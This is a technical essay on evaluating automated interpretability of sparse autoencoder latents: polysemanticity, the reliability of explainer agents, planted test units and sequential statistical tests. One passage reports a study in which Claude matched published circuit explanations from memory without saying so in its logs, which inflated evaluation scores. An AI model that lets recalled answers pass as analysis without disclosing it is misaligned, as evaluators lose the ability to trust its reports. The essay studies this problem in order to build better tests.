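On the last entry, an SAE with more directions than dimensions does not show that the target model uses superposition, because researchers choose the number of directions. The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries above have 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions. The dictionary with a frozen random decoder has just as many overlapping directions, and they have nothing to do with the target model.

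A large number of latents that recur in separate dictionaries would be better evidence. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 latents whose activations matched closely between the widest SAEs for their two embedding models. The models have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, so if each of these latents stands for a separate feature, both models represent more features than they have dimensions. Composition could inflate the count, since nine latents for combinations of three colours and three shapes might recur as reliably as latents for the six underlying features. Even so, recurrence is much stronger evidence than width alone.

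### Searching a latent that another dictionary would lack

SAGE, InterpAgent and DAFI mostly study latents, so their search paths depend on which latents the dictionary contains. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary that fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. An explainer would rightly call it polysemantic. The dictionary with 131,072 latents has a separate latent for each of these topics, and a search on any of them would probably find one meaning. The target model is the same, so the difference in verdicts comes from the dictionaries.

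That dependence is also a reason to combine the methods. When hypotheses A and B both survive a search, an explainer can test whether a broader concept C unites them only if it generates C as a hypothesis. A wider dictionary can supply candidates for C, because any latent that fires on texts about both A and B might represent it.

In the Transformers example, the question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?" activated the wide dictionary's franchise latent at 0.242 and its electrical latent at 0.032, but not its latents for the word "transform" or for change in general. A question about transformer cores activated the electrical latent at 0.177, the "transform" latent at 0.055 and the change latent at 0.022, but not the franchise latent. Only the electrical latent activated on both questions, and only weakly on the first, so the small dictionary's latent probably does have separate meanings.

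A wide dictionary would also separate commas from full stops, but we would hope to find a general punctuation latent in it that fires strongly on both. If there is one, the explainer could test it on new texts and rule out accidental pairings like the one between time and politics.

One objection is that the two methods can agree for reasons unrelated to the target model. Both work from the same activations. Dictionaries recover common features most reliably, and language models can name common concepts, so the methods will agree most easily on common features, where agreement is least informative. Both also tend to split continuous structures into pieces. Leask and colleagues mention earlier research in which a group of GPT-2 latents represented the days of the week as a circle. A dictionary could give each day its own latent, and an explainer could label every one correctly, without either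 revealing the circle.

Combining the methods still seems worthwhile because their known errors mostly have different sources, such as the explainer's limited vocabulary and the dictionary's fixed width. Agreement between one dictionary and one search is fairly weak evidence. It would be stronger if the same conclusion held with another seed, a looser sparsity limit and a different language model as the explainer.

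## Testing whether a search path reflects the model

If SAGE accepted two distinct hypotheses for a latent in one search, one in a second search and four in a third, we could learn little about the latent from the count. Nobody appears to have published enough repeated searches to show how often this happens. The nearest evidence comes from a July 2026 study of one-shot descriptions, in which van der Ben and colleagues scored the same latents many times, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

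### How much description scores depend on the procedure

The latents came from SAEs for two target models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, with between 100 and 267 latents in each comparison. Gemini Flash did all the scoring and, by default, wrote the descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues varied four things:

- the corpus that supplied the texts (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code);
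- the sample of texts, with five random draws of ten from the 100 texts that activated the latent most;
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini);
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases).

They then calculated the ICC, the share of the variance that comes from differences between latents, and treated values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and anything higher as good. Each cell gives the Pythia result first and the Apertus result second.

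| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Every score was unreliable when the corpus or the sample changed. For every score except fuzzing, the choice of texts mattered much more than the choice of language model. Some of the corpus effect may be legitimate, since a latent for Python syntax should look different on Wikipedia. But the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text.

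All five samples led to nearly identical descriptions of latent 2208, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 depending on the sample. Checking whether a score is stable therefore requires repeating the measurement, not just comparing descriptions.

The near-zero ICCs for simulation partly reflect variation that affected all the latents at once. On Pythia, the average simulation score was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. If chance had acted on each latent separately, an average over about 240 latents would have moved by only roughly 0.02, so something must have differed between whole draws, perhaps the texts used for scoring. Judging from the published means and standard deviations, removing these shared shifts would raise the ICC from −0.02 to roughly 0.12, which is still poor.

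Van der Ben and colleagues also compared these effects with the effect of changing the SAE's architecture. Architecture accounted for at most 15% of the variance they divided among the five factors, and usually 3% or less. These percentages leave out the differences between latents, so they can't replace the ICC.

None of this measures how reliable search paths are. An explainer that runs its own tests might recover from an unlucky set of starting texts, which would make its path more stable than a one-shot score. But a path also involves more choices that could vary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NeuronScope's clusters may depend on the quality and diversity of the activating texts, and a count of accepted hypotheses probably depends on them too.

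Han and colleagues start SAGE from the ten texts on Neuronpedia that activate the feature most strongly, so two runs could agree because both started from the same texts. A more demanding test would draw new starting texts for each run, including some that activate the feature less strongly.

### Varying the model and the explainer separately

Research on SHAP, which explains an individual prediction by assigning each input a share of the credit, offers a way to separate the model's contribution from the explainer's. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, SHAP might attribute most of the decision to the applicant's savings and the length of the loan. The exact calculation involves every possible subset of the inputs, so practical versions use random samples and can give different answers each time.

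In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) control two random seeds. The seed $s_m$ governs model training, and $s_e$ governs the sample of background data that SHAP uses to fill in missing inputs. They write the explanation of a case $x$ as $\phi(x; s_m, s_e)$. Retraining the model with $s_e$ fixed measures the variation due to the model, and drawing new background samples for a fixed model measures the variation due to the explainer.

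Retraining the model usually caused more disagreement than the explainer's sampling on the two small datasets, but the sampling caused more on the two large ones. The amount of disagreement also depended on the measure. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the numerical distance between two explanations almost never exceeded a reference level for random disagreement, yet the top-ranked input differed in 43% of comparisons between runs.

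Repeatability isn't enough to show that an explanation reflects the model. One variant of SHAP summarises the background data as a few cluster centres, which made repeated explanations much more alike. But on the same credit dataset, the top three input features in 78% to 90% of these explanations differed substantially from the top three with the full background data. A search path could have the same problem. If the number of accepted hypotheses depended only on the number of topics in ten fixed starting texts, it would be very repeatable, but the search could still miss any meaning that activates the latent more weakly.

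For a latent, the closest equivalent of retraining the model is to train the SAE again with a new seed, find the matching latent and repeat the search on it. This would show whether the result depends on the particular dictionary. It would work only for latents that have a match, and 42% did in Paulo and Belrose's experiment on Pythia. Retraining the target model as well would be more informative, but it would take much more compute and make the latents harder to match.

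The language model, the starting texts and the randomness of each run are all seeds on the explainer's side. Hwang and colleagues changed one seed at a time, so their design can't show whether particular explainers behave differently on particular models. This matters a great deal for search paths, because one explainer's language model might find too many meanings in computer code while another's finds too many in poetry. Detecting this requires every explainer to search on every unit several times.

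### How many explainers and how many runs

Consider the number of distinct accepted hypotheses. The count needs a fixed rule for when two hypotheses are distinct, or four paraphrases about informal French would count as four meanings. It should also leave out claims about what will not activate the unit. Let $Y_{uer}$ be the count for unit $u$ with explainer $e$ on run $r$, and write

$$Y_{uer} = \mu + U_u + E_e + I_{ue} + R_{uer}.$$

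Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $U_u$ is the unit's stable difference from it. $E_e$ is the explainer's general tendency to accept many or few hypotheses, $I_{ue}$ is its tendency specific to this unit, and $R_{uer}$ is random variation between runs.

Suppose these four terms have variances of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 (the numbers are invented). They add up to 2.0, so the unit accounts for $0.6/2.0 = 30\%$ of the variance in a single search. If a researcher averages over $m$ explainers with $n$ runs each, the unit's share becomes

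$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + \dfrac{0.5}{m} + \dfrac{0.3}{m} + \dfrac{0.6}{mn}} .$$

| Design | Searches per unit | Unit's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| one explainer, one run | 1 | 30% |
| one explainer, fifteen runs | 15 | 42% |
| three explainers, five runs each | 15 | 66% |
| fifteen explainers, one run each | 15 | 87% |

Adding more runs with one explainer soon stops helping, because averaging removes random variation but not the explainer's own tendencies. Even an unlimited number of runs would raise the share to only 43%. Splitting the same number of searches among three explainers raises it much more.

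If the aim is only to rank units, and the same explainers search on all of them, the general tendency $E_e$ raises or lowers every count equally and doesn't affect the ranking. The share is then 40% for one search and 81% for three explainers with five runs each. The tendency still matters under a fixed rule such as "two accepted hypotheses mean polysemantic", because an explainer that accepts every hypothesis would classify most units as polysemantic.

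Real variances would need to come from a pilot study with many units and preferably more than three explainers, since three give a very rough estimate of how much explainers differ. The starting texts should also vary between runs, as in the study of description scores, because otherwise their effect would look like a stable property of the unit.

### When agreement is shared bias

Averaging removes only the habits that explainers don't share. If every language model splits code into too many hypotheses, units that respond to code will have high counts with every explainer, and the calculation above will attribute this to the units, however many similar explainers are added. Suppose shared habits supply 0.2 of the 0.6 in the example. With three explainers and five runs each, the unit's apparent share is still 66%, but only $0.4/0.907 = 44\%$ comes from the unit's structure.

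Language models often have similar training data, so they are likely to share habits. Van der Ben and colleagues note a version of this problem in their own study, where Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them. Using the same model for both tasks may partly explain the high ICCs for wording.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example from the study of circuits. A circuit is a set of components in a language model that together carry out a task. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information between tokens. In one task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

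Haklay and colleagues took six circuits that earlier researchers had already explained and had Claude Opus 4.1 explain each component again. As an agent, it proposed three to five hypotheses at a time, chose experiments and revised its hypotheses. It used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. In a one-shot version, it received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation immediately. GPT-5 then tried to match the explanations to those of the earlier researchers. Overall, the agent did about as well as the one-shot version.

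But agreement with the published explanations wasn't good evidence that either version had worked them out. Without being given any experimental results, Claude could list the heads in the Mary and John circuit by layer and number and describe what they do. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. Reading the logs would not have exposed the problem, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terminology.

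The published explanations may also have contained errors. One described a head as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. An agent that correctly disagreed with a published explanation would lose marks.

### Scrambling the evidence and swapping the parts

To find out whether Claude was relying on its memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real experimental results with scrambled ones:

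$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{original} + \alpha\times\text{scrambled}.$$

Accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so the results did matter. Below that level it hardly changed, perhaps because Claude filled the gaps from memory or recognised the original pattern through the noise.

The same idea would work well for search paths. A researcher could give the explainer starting texts from one latent, then answer its tests with scrambled activations or with activations from an unrelated latent. If the explainer still accepted two distinct hypotheses as often as it does with the real activations, the number of hypotheses it accepts would mostly reflect the explainer itself. The comparison would also show how many hypotheses an explainer accepts when the evidence is worthless.

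Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs neither human explanations nor a language-model judge. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the target model's predictions. For heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, they separately swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and the weights that determine what information it passes on (OV). They define the distance between the heads as

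$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\Big),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities for the next token change. They then calculate a silhouette score, which is high if heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups.

| Task and target model | Random groups | Earlier researchers | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
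|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both versions of the system beat random grouping on every task in the table but mostly did worse than the earlier researchers. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published groups, but on Pythia there was almost no relationship.

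A similar swap could help test for feature splitting. If the latents for "can't" and "won't" are fragments of a single feature in the target model, exchanging their decoder directions should change the model's predictions very little. The researcher would also need to check that switching both latents off does change the predictions, because swapping two latents that have no effect would change nothing either.

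### Units with known answers

Repeated searches measure consistency. To measure accuracy, researchers need units whose meanings they already know, and they can build such units from existing latents. Let $a_S(T)$ be the activation of a latent for Socrates on text $T$, and $a_L(T)$ the activation of one for Los Angeles. If $m_S$ and $m_L$ are the highest activations of the two latents, the joined unit

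$$u(T) = \max\left(\frac{a_S(T)}{m_S},\; \frac{a_L(T)}{m_L}\right)$$

responds to both topics at similar strength. The explainer would receive $u(T)$ after each test, with no sign that the unit was artificial. Several kinds of planted unit would be useful.

| Planted unit | Correct answer | What a wrong answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| a single latent for one word | one meaning | the explainer finds meanings that aren't there |
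| Socrates joined with Los Angeles | two meanings | the explainer misses a clear second meaning |
| the same pair, with Los Angeles at 30% strength | two meanings | the explainer dismisses weaker activations as noise |
| "can't" joined with "won't" | one broader meaning, if the researchers have agreed to group contractions | the explainer fails to look for a shared concept |

The source latents should have triggers that a simple program can check, such as a particular word. If a language model were used to label them as monosemantic, its mistakes would carry over into the ground-truth labels. Joined units may also be easier to detect than natural ones, whose second meanings could be weak or irregular, so the detection rate on joined units is probably higher than it would be on natural ones.

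Testing explainers on known answers goes back at least to 2023, when Schwettmann and colleagues built the FIND benchmark. Some of its functions imitate neurons by returning a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a word relates to a hidden concept. For the concept "road transport", "car" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13 and "airplane" almost zero. GPT-4 tested 25 words and described the function as selective for ground transportation, which is close but slightly too broad.

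Schwettmann and colleagues judged a description by whether another language model could use it to pick the right example from three. On the concept functions, GPT-4 succeeded 56% of the time when it had to choose all its own test words. It tended to begin with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help find a concept like arachnids. It succeeded 89% of the time when it only read ten examples, two of them related to the concept, and 89% again when it could also run experiments.

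Experiments helped more with functions that represent a relation, such as a country and its capital. The success rate was 78% with experiments alone, 74% with examples alone and 92% with both. Some of these functions had a deliberate gap. For example, one returned "undefined" for countries in Asia but gave other capitals correctly. Such gaps resemble absorption, and Schwettmann and colleagues found that agents could miss small ones.

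GPT-4's instructions for the concept functions included a warning that a function might respond to more than one concept. The success rates measure how well a description fits, but not how often GPT-4 reported two concepts when there was only one. A test of whether GPT-4 flags polysemanticity correctly would also need that rate.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 20% of units are polysemantic, and that an explainer flags 80% of those and 30% of the monosemantic units. Out of 1,000 units, the results would be as follows.

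| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Monosemantic | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Only 160 of the 400 flags (40%) are correct. Even if an explainer catches most polysemantic units, most of its flags can still be wrong because monosemantic units are much more common. The absence of a flag is more informative here, since only 40 of the 600 unflagged units (about 7%) are polysemantic.

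In general, if $\pi$ is the share of units that are polysemantic, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 30% to 5% would raise this share from 40% to 80%, while raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would increase it only to 45%. The single-word latents and joined contractions in the list of planted units therefore deserve at least as much attention as the joined topics.

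The formula also shows that a second explainer adds less evidence when it shares the first one's biases. If two explainers have these error rates and make their mistakes independently, a unit that both flag has a 64% chance of being polysemantic. If they always make the same mistakes, the second flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 40%. Researchers can test which case is closer to the truth by checking whether both explainers raise false alarms on the same planted units.

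No study appears to report both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for a polysemanticity flag that comes from a search path. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give one example of a latent that InterpAgent flagged and one that it didn't, but neither has an independently known number of meanings. The published examples from SAGE and the average counts from NeuronScope describe those systems' outputs but don't measure how often they are correct.

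*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) measures polysemanticity in vision model neurons without using a search. It examines whether the image patches associated with a neuron form separate clusters, whether the clusters match different categories, and whether a model that links images to words gives each cluster its own label. As the title indicates, the index is calibrated against a null, a baseline for what would occur without real polysemanticity. Path-based flags need a similar baseline, which searches with scrambled activations could provide.

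Published error rates would apply only to the settings in which they were measured, because a different language model, turn limit or prompt could change both rates. The number of planted units also affects their precision. With 100 monosemantic controls, an observed false-alarm rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If the other rates in the example stay the same, the share of correct flags could range from 34% to 49%.

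### Tests that remain valid when the search stops early

Some false alarms come from the stopping rule. InterpAgent can stop once its leading hypothesis is stable, and SAGE can stop once GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, so either search can end when the evidence happens to look good.

This makes ordinary significance tests misleading. Suppose a researcher checks for a difference at the 5% level after each new batch of texts and stops at the first significant result. If there is no real difference, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% with five checks and 19% with ten, assuming equal batches and normally distributed measurements.

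An anytime-valid test avoids the problem by using a likelihood ratio as a running score. Suppose that a unit fires on up to 20% of texts about unrelated topics because of noise, and the question is whether it fires on texts about Los Angeles more often than that. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the unit fires on the $t$-th Los Angeles text and 0 if it doesn't. With $p_0 = 0.2$ as the noise level and $q = 0.6$ as a guess at the rate for a real second meaning, the score after $n$ texts is

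$$M_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{q^{x_t}(1-q)^{1-x_t}}{p_0^{x_t}(1-p_0)^{1-x_t}} .$$

The score starts at 1. Each text that activates the unit multiplies it by $0.6/0.2 = 3$, and each text that doesn't multiplies it by $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. If the unit responds only at the noise level, the expected multiplier is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the score has no tendency to grow. A result known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that

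$$\Pr\big(M_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\big) \le \alpha .$$

$\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the score has to reach 20. If five texts come out active, inactive, active, active and active, the score goes from 3 to 1.5, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5. It passes 20 on the fifth text, so the explainer may stop. A poor guess for $q$ makes the test slower, but the guarantee still holds.

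Flagging a feature as having two meanings should require both topics to score at least 20. If the explainer tries five candidates for the second meaning, a simple correction is to raise the threshold for each of those candidates to 100.

The guarantee holds only if the noise level applies to each new text, whatever happened on the earlier ones. If the explainer learns that the unit responds to commas and starts filling its Los Angeles texts with commas, the score will grow because of the commas rather than Los Angeles. Drawing the texts at random from a corpus would prevent this, as would having another language model write them without access to the activations.

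These tests limit only the errors that come from chance. If a unit responds to large cities in general, separate hypotheses about Los Angeles and Tokyo could both pass, and only a test of the broader concept would prevent a false alarm.

### From what activates a latent to what it does

A search could pass all of these tests without showing whether the target model uses the latent in the way the description suggests. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activations on ordinary texts generally don't determine what changing the latent will do. Ordinary texts show how the model's output changes along the directions in which its activations naturally vary. Steering or switching off a latent can move the activations in another direction, and two models that behave identically on all the observed texts could respond to that change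 in opposite ways.

In one example, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. An activation-based method ranked 39 latents by their importance for the task. Switching off the top latent barely affected the probability, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

One experiment compared two ways of predicting whether switching off a latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer, across four combinations of model and SAE. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes, had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect. Predictions from the statistical association between activations and outputs had the right sign in 17% to 35%.

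If a latent appears to represent both Socrates and Los Angeles, researchers can test whether the model uses it for both by switching it off separately on texts about each. If the output changes only on the Socrates texts, that is evidence that the model uses the latent only for Socrates, even though it responds to both topics.
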